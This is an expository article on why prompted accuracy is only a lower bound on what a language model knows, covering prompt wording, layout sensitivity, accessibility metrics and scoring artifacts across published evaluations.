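# Few-shot and zero-shot prompting as lower bounds on what a language model knows

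## What a prompted score can and cannot show

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its predictions. This first stage produces a base model, which can only continue text. The assistants most people use are chat models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions and converse.

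A language model stores many facts in its weights as it learns to predict text, and the usual way to find out which ones is to ask it questions. The text given to the model is the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps some instructions, while a few-shot prompt also puts several solved examples, or demonstrations, before the question. Neither changes the weights. Evaluators usually write one template, a fixed text and layout, insert each test question into it, and report the share the model gets right, which is called its prompted accuracy.

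Researchers often use prompted accuracy as a measure of knowledge, but a model may know a fact and still answer wrongly because of how the question is worded. Elicitation is any procedure meant to get a model to show what it knows or can do. An elicitation failure is a wrong answer to a question that the model would get right with a different prompt or light training. Telling elicitation failures from ignorance matters most for expert-hard questions, which most people, and often specialists from other fields, get wrong. Few evaluators can tell by looking at a wrong answer to such a question whether it comes from ignorance or a bad prompt.

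### From question to score

The software engineer Kevin Lacker published a typical few-shot prompt in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, an informal trial of GPT-3, the base model OpenAI released in 2020. The prompt begins with five factual questions and their answers, covering life expectancy in the United States, the president in 1955 and his party, the president before George W. Bush, and the winner of the 1995 World Series. Lacker added a new question at the end and let the model write what followed. The examples show that the text is a quiz with short, truthful answers, but they don't help with the content of the new question. Without them, a base model has no way to tell that the text is such a quiz, because in its training text a question might just as well be followed by another question or a joke.

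Scoring methods vary. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a test that turns each fact into a sentence with a gap and checks how highly the model ranks the true word against every other word in a fixed vocabulary. Recent tests let the model write freely. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sampled eight answers to each question. A second model marked the answers, and a question passed if more than half of the answers that could be marked were right. Repeated sampling makes sense because the model outputs a set of probabilities. An evaluator can take the most likely token every time or sample tokens at random, and this setting can change the answer. Such settings are simplest to treat as part of the prompt.

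### Why a right answer weighs more than a wrong one

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) first described prompted scores as a lower bound on what a language model knows, in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*. They tested BERT, a model that fills gaps in sentences. Given "DirectX is developed by" followed by a gap, BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft, the right answer, second. With "created" in place of "developed", it ranked Microsoft narrowly ahead of Intel. A tester who used only the original sentence would have recorded that BERT does not know who made DirectX. Jiang and colleagues concluded that a badly chosen prompt can miss facts the model knows, so a score under any one prompt is a lower bound.

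The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) tweeted on 17 July that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, some other prompt and settings eventually worked. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post about the effect of prompts on the model's fiction, likewise argues that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work.

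A right answer is much stronger evidence that a model knows something than a wrong answer is that it doesn't, but only when the question has many possible answers. Suppose that under a certain prompt, a model that knows the answer gives it 70% of the time, and a model that doesn't know it guesses it 1% of the time, as might happen if the answer could be any of a hundred names. A right answer then multiplies the odds that the model knows by 70, while a wrong answer divides them by only 3.3 (99% over 30%). If the question instead offers four options, the model that doesn't know the answer guesses it 25% of the time. With the 70% unchanged, a right answer multiplies the odds by 2.8 and a wrong one divides them by 2.5, so on a single multiple-choice item the two are almost equally strong evidence.

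Gwern's sentence is also too strong about absence. Wrong answers under many different prompts are evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but similar prompts tend to fail for the same reasons, so this evidence is weaker than it would be if the failures were independent.

Evidence from Calderon and colleagues suggests that recent models quite often fail on facts that they hold. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 95–98% of the facts after reading the Wikipedia passage that led up to them. When the question stood alone and the models had no chance to reason first, they failed on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. The scoring was strict, since a model had to answer four questions about each fact, two of which went from the object back to the subject. A more lenient rule would have narrowed the gap. Even so, more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors concerned facts that it had reproduced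 in the other setting. Facts from Wikipedia are fairly prominent, so this share may well be lower for specialist material.

Missing knowledge is therefore only one of several possible causes of a wrong answer. The model may also misread the task, give the right answer in a form that the scoring does not accept, or imitate a speaker who would not know the answer. Such imitation can occur because training on human writing teaches a model to continue text by ill-informed people as well as by experts.

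### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

*Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* also includes a much-discussed exchange. When Lacker asked how many eyes a blade of grass has, GPT-3 answered that it has one. It also answered that there are three bonks in a quoit and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 did not quite know how to object that a question is nonsense.

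Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded with a different prompt. It introduced a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two nonsense questions with that reply. GPT-3 then replied "yo be real" to the question about bonks. Cammarata explained that the model completes the text as the AI in the text would, rather than trying to be right. None of Lacker's five examples had suggested that this AI might reject a question.

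*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a longer test, with more examples of both sensible and nonsense questions in the prompt. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions, missing only one about the volume of a square. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions, and five of the seven it rejected asked for things it could not have known, such as the password to Larry Page's email. Both figures are needed because a model that replied "yo be real" to everything would score 15 out of 15 on the nonsense questions. The average of the two success rates is 87%, whereas giving the same reply to every question would average 50%. So GPT-3 had some of the ability that Lacker had found missing.

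A prompted score does not show how well GPT-3 can tell sensible questions from nonsense. With Cammarata's prompt, the token that begins "yo be real" had a probability of 36% on the bonks question, and the runner-up, at 17.5%, led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks. Superficial cues also affected the result. GPT-3 at first rejected the question of how a computer hard drive works, apparently because both examples that began with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" examples fixed this. When the tester rewrote the nonsense examples as similar but sensible questions, GPT-3 rejected six of the eight, including the question of why Hawaii has so many rainbows.

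Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating the ordinary from the unusual. To test this, he wrote a prompt that allowed three replies: the answer, "I don't know", and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, which is an odd but meaningful question. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Of the questions it answered, it got five right and two wrong. From this very small sample, Davis judged the sorting better than chance but certainly not reliable.

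The post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* used the same device to answer the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. A further objection in its comments was that telling the model some questions will be nonsense makes the task easier. One commenter guessed that a model might start from a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a question is nonsense, and that the warning could raise this to about 1 in 3. Crude cues, such as words that rarely occur together, could then be enough for the model to identify the nonsense questions.

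But the asymmetry also applies to the sceptics' evidence. One of them had noted that GPT-3 called a question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents nonsense. Another commenter reran it with different sampling settings and got names, though they were apparently off by one generation. Davis's reading still fits the results best, including the rainbows. Cammarata's prompt revealed a rough sensitivity to odd questions that Lacker's prompt had completely hidden, but it gave little reason to think GPT-3 understood why they were odd.

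### Three meanings of "knows"

Part of that disagreement was over the meaning of "knowledge". *Defining Knowledge* (2024) argues that researchers use the term somewhat haphazardly when discussing language models, and reports a survey in which philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions. It helps to distinguish three meanings.

Under the narrowest definition of knowledge, a model knows a fact if it gives the correct answer to the specific prompt used. Jiang and colleagues adopted this as a working definition, requiring the model's top-ranked word to be the correct one, though they argued that it undercounts what a model knows.

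In a more generous sense, a model knows a fact if it answers correctly under some reasonable prompt. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this precise in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*. They consider all the ways of asking about a fact and set a threshold above 0.5 for the probability of the right answer. Knowledge is prompt-agnostic if the probability clears the threshold under every wording, prompt-sensitive if it does so under only some, and unanswerable if it does so under none. Prompt-sensitive knowledge counts as inside the model's knowledge boundary.

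Much then depends on what counts as "reasonable". Yin and colleagues require the prompt to keep the meaning of the original question. Calderon and colleagues allow more help. They call a fact encoded if the model can supply it when given the source passage, typically about 100 words, up to just before the answer. They reserve "knows" for facts that the model gets right in every phrasing and direction tried, which is stricter than success under one prompt. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied the first token of the correct answer. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. The token carries information about the answer, so Sok and colleagues call these errors "cue-recoverable" and do not infer knowledge from the correction alone. That seems right, because a prompt that only someone with the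 answer could write is not a reasonable way of asking.

Lastly, a model may hold information internally, whether or not it can say it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one and measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They use the model's output probabilities to score external knowledge, and a simple classifier, trained on the model's activations for separate questions, to score internal knowledge. Across three open models and about 1,700 test questions, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

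That last figure should be read with caution for two reasons. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) prefer prompting because it gives a lower bound, whereas classifiers of this kind add learned parameters of their own and can give false positives. Gekhman and colleagues also put each question in a single wording, so a thousand failures all came from one prompt. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of this hidden knowledge might come out under another.

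### One prompt, the best prompt, any prompt

Take a test of N questions and a stated class of prompts, say ten paraphrases of one template. Let c(p, i) be 1 if the model answers question i correctly under prompt p, and 0 if it does not. Three quantities follow:

- S(p), the accuracy under prompt p, is the average of c(p, i) over the N questions.
- max S(p) is the highest value of S(p) that any single prompt in the class reaches.
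- The per-question oracle takes, for each question, the highest c(p, i) that any prompt in the class achieves, and averages those. It counts a question as known if any prompt gets it right.

A small invented case with two prompts and five questions shows how they differ.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Either prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | wrong | right |
| Question 2 | right | right | right |
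| Question 3 | wrong | right | right |
| Question 4 | wrong | right | right |
| Question 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Score | 40% | 60% | 80% |

Here S(A) is 40%, max S(p) is 60% and the oracle is 80%. This order cannot reverse. S(p) never exceeds the maximum, because the maximum is taken over all the prompts, including p. The maximum never exceeds the oracle, because the oracle counts every question the best prompt gets right, plus any that only other prompts get right. The two are equal only when the best prompt gets right every question that any prompt does. The gaps can be wide in practice. For the smaller BERT model, Jiang and colleagues got 31.1% with hand-written prompts, 34.1% with the best single prompt for each type of fact from a set that added paraphrases, and 47.9% with the oracle over that set.

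S(p) matches the narrow meaning of "knows", and the oracle is meant to match "under some reasonable prompt", with the prompt chosen separately for each question. The maximum lies between them and measures how much a single fixed prompt can elicit. It is the prompted ceiling if the evaluator estimates it on fresh questions and states the search budget. None of the three measures can detect information that the model holds but that no prompt in the class elicits.

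The oracle has a serious defect because it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that guesses at random among four options, independently under each of ten prompts, gets at least one right answer on 94% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Yin and colleagues saw the effect with false statements, which no model can know as facts. LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta, judged 13.9% of these statements true when each was tested with one randomly chosen wording, and 36.5% true under at least one wording.

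A score S(p) is meaningless unless the prompt p is reported with it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't describe how those capabilities were elicited. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which, on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

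### When the score really is a lower bound

Suppose that some reasonable prompt would bring out the right answer to a share K of the test's questions. Under the prompt p in use, the model gives a share r of those answers, and it hits on the right answer to a share g of the remaining questions without knowing it. Its expected score is

S(p) = K × r + (1 − K) × g

Only the term K × r is sure to stay at or below K. If K is 40%, r is 90% and g is 25%, the score is 36% plus 15%, or 51%, which is eleven points above K. A raw score can therefore overstate what the model knows, and the evaluator has to correct it for lucky guesses before treating it as a lower bound. Open-ended questions have the same problem. On the LAMA questions that Jiang and colleagues used, always giving the most common answer for each type of fact scored 22.0%, while BERT scored 31.1%.

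The prompt must also not give away the answers. If it does, g rises for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. This would happen if an evaluator scored Sok and colleagues' first-token cue as an ordinary prompt. One useful check, from Yin and colleagues, is to run the same method on false facts. With LLaMA 2 and one wording per fact, a zero-shot prompt drew out 1.3% of the false answers, and a few-shot prompt built from similar entries in the dataset drew out 4.6%. The extra points may come from leakage or from better-aimed guessing, and neither should count as knowledge.

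Finally, the evaluator must not choose the prompt using the same questions that produce the score. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, the tester saw GPT-3 fail the hard-drive question, changed the prompt until it passed, and counted the question among the 29 successes. One such question in 36 has little effect on the score, but an automatic search can repeat this adjustment thousands of times. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by using a separate set of facts to choose their prompts.

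Under these conditions, the corrected score estimates K × r, which cannot exceed K, although the estimate may be somewhat high on a short test. The gap, K × (1 − r), is the share of questions missed because that prompt failed to elicit what the model knows.

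## Wording and layout of the question

Replacing a word in a prompt with a synonym, or adding a colon or a blank line, cannot affect which facts a model's weights hold. But it can affect whether the model answers correctly, and so the share r of known answers that the prompt draws out. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about how much of the measured instability comes from the models and how much from the programs that grade their answers.

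### How a small change reaches the answer

A language model computes its probabilities for the next token from the tokens in the prompt, and any of them can affect the result. An extra space or a misspelling can break a word into different tokens, and a paraphrase replaces many tokens at once. These changes can therefore alter the model's probabilities even when a reader would consider the question the same.

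A rewording is more likely to change a model's answer when the leading candidates have similar probabilities. Suppose that under one wording a model gives the right name a probability of 45% and a wrong name 40%. A rewording that moves four percentage points from the right name to the wrong one leaves them at 41% and 44%, so an evaluator who always takes the most likely token now records a wrong answer. If the probabilities had been 90% and 5%, the same shift would not have changed the answer. BERT's choice between Intel and Microsoft was close, as in the first example. The effect can grow in longer answers because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

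Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, showed that a prompt's layout clearly affects the model's internal activations. They set out the same questions in ten layouts and recorded LLaMA-2-7B's activations just before it began to answer. A simple classifier, given a compressed version of those activations, identified the layout with at least 98% accuracy on each of the 31 tasks.

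The same paper contains the best-known measurement of how layout affects scores. Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar that generates plausible layouts by varying capitalization, separators, spacing and list numbering without changing the words. They tested ten random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

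In one task, the model had to identify the type of stereotype in a short passage from four options. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model was probably favouring the wrong labels under the first layout. There was no general rule for finding a good layout. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another.

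### Typos, padding and paraphrase in newer models

Those were models of 2023, and developers have since trained models on far more varied instructions. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta revised in October 2026, tested whether the problem has gone away. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, which range from school science to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The changes fall into four groups:

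- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or drop common words such as "of".
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- Augmentation adds text, such as a persona or an emotional appeal.
- Paraphrase, written by GPT-4o, replaces words, changes the syntax or rewords freely.

A judge model checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes and found that 99.8% kept the information needed to answer. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, so that it always took the most likely token. The instructions allowed every model to reason in writing before putting a letter inside an answer tag. The table gives average accuracy on the unchanged questions, without demonstrations, and the points lost under three kinds of change.

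| Model | Unchanged questions | Typos | Quotation marks | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 21.6 | −1.8 (a gain) |

Paraphrasing the questions lowered most models' scores by about a point or less. GPT-5 lost more, but its loss varied so much between benchmarks that the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, and the figure may not hold for GPT-5 with more reasoning. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase by another language model may make a question easier by standardising its language. Paraphrases by people may help less.

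Typos lowered every model's accuracy more than paraphrase did, but by default each word in the question had a 50% chance of being selected for typos. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, added only a few misspellings and kept the text easy to read. They measured consistency, the share of versions on which a model gives its most common answer to a question. Averaged over four families of open models, consistency on questions with a fixed answer was 93.8% for both misspellings and paraphrase. A few misspellings therefore seem to do no more harm than rewording, and accuracy falls as typos accumulate.

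Reasoning step by step before answering only slightly reduced the effect of typos, dropped words and extra spaces. Together, these errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.79 points when it answered directly and 2.38 points when it reasoned first.

### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt and how much from some questions being harder than others. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let D stand for the question, and let P stand for the version of the prompt. The total variance then splits into two parts:

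Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term measures how much the success rate, taken over all versions of a question, differs between questions. The second is the average variance within a question, which is a × (1 − a) for a question with success rate a. For example, if four questions have success rates of 100%, 100%, 50% and 0%, the total variance is 0.234, of which 0.172 comes from differences between questions. The remaining 0.0625 comes from the third question, the only one on which the prompt made a difference. Prompt effects therefore account for 27% of the total, a share that Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score.

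The share of variance attributed to the prompt was roughly half for most of the open models and a little over a quarter for the two commercial models. These figures are upper bounds because each model answered each version only once, so any variation that would have appeared on repeating the same version counts as a prompt effect. Even a large share can be a small effect if the total variance is small.

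On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on GPQA, prompt effects made up more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models have become about equally competent and the remaining differences come from how they handle altered text. GPQA's difficulty may also contribute. A model that doesn't know the answer to an expert-level question has to pick one of four options on weak grounds, and almost any change to the text may change its choice. Some of the prompt variance on such questions probably reflects ignorance rather than knowledge that the model failed to show.

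### Accessibility

Rewording questions can change many individual answers but leave the total score steady, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from four benchmarks. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wording of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and an average of 37.4% when the paraphrases were included. Yet on 29.7% of the questions, its replies were a mix of at least two of the possible grades (right, wrong and not attempted).

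Sadrieh (2026), in the Potsdam master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that in four models a single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability in individual results came from how particular phrasings interacted with particular examples. An evaluator who picks the template with the best average will therefore still get wrong answers to some questions that the model would have answered correctly with another template.

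In October 2026, the Maryland group behind the paraphrase study proposed a way to measure this for each question. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's accessibility as the probability that a model answers it correctly when one of its reasonable wordings is chosen at random and everything else, including the instructions and scoring, stays the same. The group estimates accessibility as the share of tested wordings that the model answers correctly, so a question answered correctly in six of eight wordings has an estimated accessibility of 75% for that model.

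They then call a question reliable for a model if the model gets it right under every tested wording, absent if it gets it right under none, and brittle if it gets it right under some but not all. The latent share of a benchmark is the share of questions that the model gets right under at least one wording, which includes both the reliable and the brittle questions. It is the per-question oracle of the previous section, with paraphrases as the class of prompts.

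Ordinary benchmark accuracy must lie between the reliable share and the latent share, because the benchmark's own wording is one of the wordings tested. A question that the model answers correctly in every wording is also answered correctly in the benchmark's, so accuracy cannot be lower than the reliable share. Any question it answers correctly in the benchmark's wording has at least one successful wording, so accuracy cannot be higher than the latent share. The brittle share is the difference between the latent and reliable shares.

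Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question. They discarded near copies and kept only versions that two other models judged equivalent and that passed a separate test of mutual entailment. Human annotators agreed with this filter on 97–98% of 1,072 pairs. Each benchmark had a median of seven to ten wordings per question, and 18 to 21 models answered it without extended reasoning. The table gives the median over models for each column separately, so the rows may not add up exactly.

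| Benchmark | What it tests | Accuracy | Reliable | Latent | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| BFCL | calling software tools | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |
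| GSM8K | school mathematics | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |

Many recorded failures thus depend on how the question was worded. On GSM8K, the median model could solve 64% of the problems it had missed when they were reworded, and 28% under most wordings. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 56% and 13%.

Like any oracle score, the latent share includes lucky guesses. Guessing independently among four options under seven wordings would give a latent share of 87%, which matches the median on MMLU. That figure alone is therefore not evidence of knowledge, although real models do not guess independently and get nearly half of MMLU right under every wording. Lucky guesses are much less likely on SimpleQA, where the model has to produce a name or date itself.

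### One success or every success

Two models with the same average accessibility can be useful for different things. For a question with accessibility A, Access@k is the chance that at least one of k random wordings succeeds, 1 − (1 − A)^k, and Reliable@k is the chance that all k succeed, A^k. The benchmark score for each metric is its average over questions.

Two models could both average 50% accessibility on the same four questions, the first with accessibilities of 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, and the second with 100%, 50%, 50% and 0%.

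| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable share | 50% | 25% |
| Latent share | 50% | 75% |
| Access@2 | 50% | 62.5% |
| Reliable@2 | 50% | 37.5% |
| Access@5 | 50% | 73.4% |
| Reliable@5 | 50% | 26.6% |

The second model is better for a user who can check answers and try again, and the first for a user who needs the same question to work every time. As k grows, Access@k approaches the latent share and Reliable@k approaches the reliable share. At k = 2 the two measures add up to twice the average accessibility, so if a model's average stays the same, it can gain on one measure only by losing on the other.

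With real data, the evaluator knows only the results on the wordings tested. If a model answers a question correctly under three of seven wordings, then three of the 21 possible pairs of wordings contain two successes and 15 contain at least one. Reliable@2 for that question is therefore 14% and Access@2 is 71%. Squaring three-sevenths would give 18% for Reliable@2, which is too high because it allows the same wording to be drawn twice.

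The trade-off is common among real models. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points. In 53% of these pairs, one model scored higher on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. On the tool-calling benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini scored 9.6 points higher than the small open model Qwen3 1.7B on Reliable@5 but 6.8 points lower on Access@5.

Of the two scores, Access@k is closer to "correct under some reasonable prompt" as a standard for what a model knows, and Reliable@k is close to the strict standard that Calderon and colleagues set. Measuring both takes no more model calls than an ordinary test if half the questions are asked in two wordings each, instead of all of them in one. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this method estimated the average accessibility and both two-wording scores within five points in at least 95%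 of trials.

### Rewording against asking again

A model can also change its answer when the wording stays the same, if the evaluator samples tokens at random. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of sampling, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question from three benchmarks and sampled five answers to each wording. They compared how often two answers differed in correctness when the wording was the same and when it was different.

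In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers disagreed more often between different wordings than between repeated samples of one wording. Qwen3 8B's answers on TruthfulQA, for example, disagreed in 6.6% of repeated samples and in 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. The one exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model answered only about 1% of questions correctly, so few correct answers could change. An evaluator with five attempts therefore learns more about what a model can do by using five wordings. Compared with five samples of one wording, this raised the chance of at least one success in these tests by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

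Part of the brittle share is still noise. Even when an evaluator always takes the most likely token, the software that runs a model can produce slightly different results from run to run. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the full GSM8K test on four models with identical settings, only 1.2–2.3% of individual results changed. But each question had several wordings, so the estimated accessibility changed for 5.5–11.6% of questions. Some of the 20% of GSM8K questions that count as brittle may therefore do so only because one answer changed by chance. Testing more wordings, however, can only increase the brittle share, by turning reliable or absent questions into brittle ones.

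### Larger models, thinking and optimised prompts

Faghih and colleagues used accessibility to examine 119 changes to models or prompts. Moving to a larger model in the same family usually improved every measure. On MMLU, the average step up in size raised accuracy from 67.2% to 75.3%, the reliable share from 47.0% to 56.1% and the latent share from 85.8% to 90.4%. However, 19% of the questions became less accessible.

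Extended thinking, in which a model writes out a long line of reasoning before it answers, had mixed effects on the Qwen3 models. It helped on mathematics and raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 39.5% to 54.0%. On MMLU, accuracy fell by 3 points and the reliable share by 10.9, while the latent share rose by about 3, so the models reached more answers but did so less dependably. The MMLU result is uncertain because the scoring program has to find the chosen option in the model's text, and an occasional unreadable answer would produce much the same pattern. Asking models to reason step by step, without switching on a thinking mode, made almost no net difference on TruthfulQA, where 21% of questions became more accessible and 20% became less accessible.

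Automatic prompt optimisers, which rewrite the instructions to improve a score, raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 49.0% to 56.7% but lowered it by 2.6 points on GSM8K, where the models had initially scored 92.2%. On TruthfulQA, the reliable share rose by 9 points and the latent share by 4.5. Most of that improvement came from more reliably eliciting answers that some wording could already produce. An optimised prompt therefore does not always give a tighter lower bound than the prompt it replaces.

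### Is the instability in the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. Evaluators have often scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the options, without letting it write a reply. This can mislead when the template changes. If the instructions ask for a reply that starts with "I have chosen option", a model that follows them should write "I" first, and the probability it gives to a bare "B" at that point is a poor guide to its choice. Rules that search a written reply for an exact pattern can fail similarly.

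Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and scored the answers both by rigid rules and with a second model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. (They also report a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but this is impossible for 12 scores with such a small standard deviation, so they probably mean 1.7.) The judge also made the ranking of four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. Llama 2 showed the same improvement, so recent training does not explain it.

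This result probably explains much of the older findings. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored their tasks by ranking the options' probabilities, and the choice of scoring method mattered in their own data. When they required the reply to begin with the expected answer, 24% of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least five points, compared with 11% when they ranked the options.

Some of the larger losses in *Brittlebench* also seem to come from unreadable answers. With demonstrations and quotation marks in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 10.7% on the multiple-choice tests. Guessing among four or five options would score 20–25%, so many of its replies must have lacked an answer that the scoring program could read. For Claude Opus 4.5, typos, dropped words and extra spaces lowered its score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results. A separate analysis of step-by-step reasoning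 left out replies with no readable answer, and there the same changes lowered its score by 2.8 points when it answered without such reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two analyses weight the benchmarks differently, so unreadable answers may explain only part of the gap.

A third kind of loss occurs when altered wording causes errors in how the model writes its answer. When Romanou and colleagues applied the word-level changes to programming tasks, the average success rate of Qwen3 32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the models copied the altered text, such as split words, into their code and the code no longer ran. Although the code failed, it often still contained the intended logic.

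Rigid scoring does not explain all of this sensitivity. Faghih and colleagues scored open questions with several judge models and mathematics with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and they still found a brittle share of 55% on TruthfulQA and about 24% on MATH-500. Kamal and colleagues converted every reply to a common set of labels, so that "1" and "A" counted as the same choice. Changes of layout still lowered consistency on questions with fixed answers to 87.3%, compared with 93.8% for paraphrase. Changing the order of the options lowered consistency far more, but that concerns the form of the answer.

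The human marking in *Flaw or Artifact?* also weakens its broader claim that templates barely matter. Three students, rather than a scoring program, marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On SimpleQA, 88% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, but on GPQA, whose questions are hard even for experts, only 52% did. Gemma 2 was marked right under some templates and wrong under others on the remaining 48% of GPQA questions. Hua and colleagues take the overall agreement of 73% as support for their claim, which seems too generous.

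Two further differences explain most of the remaining conflict. First, Faghih and colleagues reworded the question, whereas Hua and colleagues varied only the text around it. For SimpleQA, their templates added a sentence such as an invitation to think like a detective. Second, Hua and colleagues mainly report how much total accuracy varies, which can be very little even when individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. On the evidence so far, an evaluator who sees large swings in a capable chat model's total score should suspect the scoring first, but changes on individual questions are mostly real.

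### Low scores on factual questions

SimpleQA differs from the other benchmarks because most of its questions are absent for every model tested. The median model got 2.9% right in the original wording and 6.5% right in at least one wording. Rewording therefore produced a correct answer for only about 4% of the questions the model had missed, compared with 64% on GSM8K. This makes poor wording a weak explanation for such a low score. Wording matters more for stronger models, with the brittle share on SimpleQA reaching 27.5% for the most brittle model.

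Failure under every tested wording does not mean that no wording would work. A question with an accessibility of 20% has a 21% chance of failing seven random wordings in a row (0.8⁷). Seven straight failures are good evidence only against accessibilities above about 35%. Some absent questions would no doubt become brittle with a hundred paraphrases, but so few questions were brittle across the first seven wordings that there is little sign that many would.

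A SimpleQA score also counts unanswered questions as failures. In one test by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4o got 20.9% right and 25.5% wrong and left 53.6% unanswered. When they had models write their own paraphrases of a question before answering it, six of the seven models scored higher. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3%, but it left far fewer questions unanswered, and its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Among the questions it attempted, the share it got right fell from 19% to 15%, so most of its gain seems to have come from guessing more often. GPT-4.1 had a smaller gain, from 39.4% to 41.8%, but its success rate on attempted questions rose slightly, from 44% to 45%, which is compatible with better recall.

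All these paraphrases gave the model the bare question under the same instructions, without the surrounding passage that let GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reproduce nearly all the facts in the tests by Calderon and colleagues. If a model needs help beyond rewording to recall a fact, such as room to reason or a few solved examples, it can fail on every paraphrase and still know the answer.

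## Choice and order of the examples in the prompt

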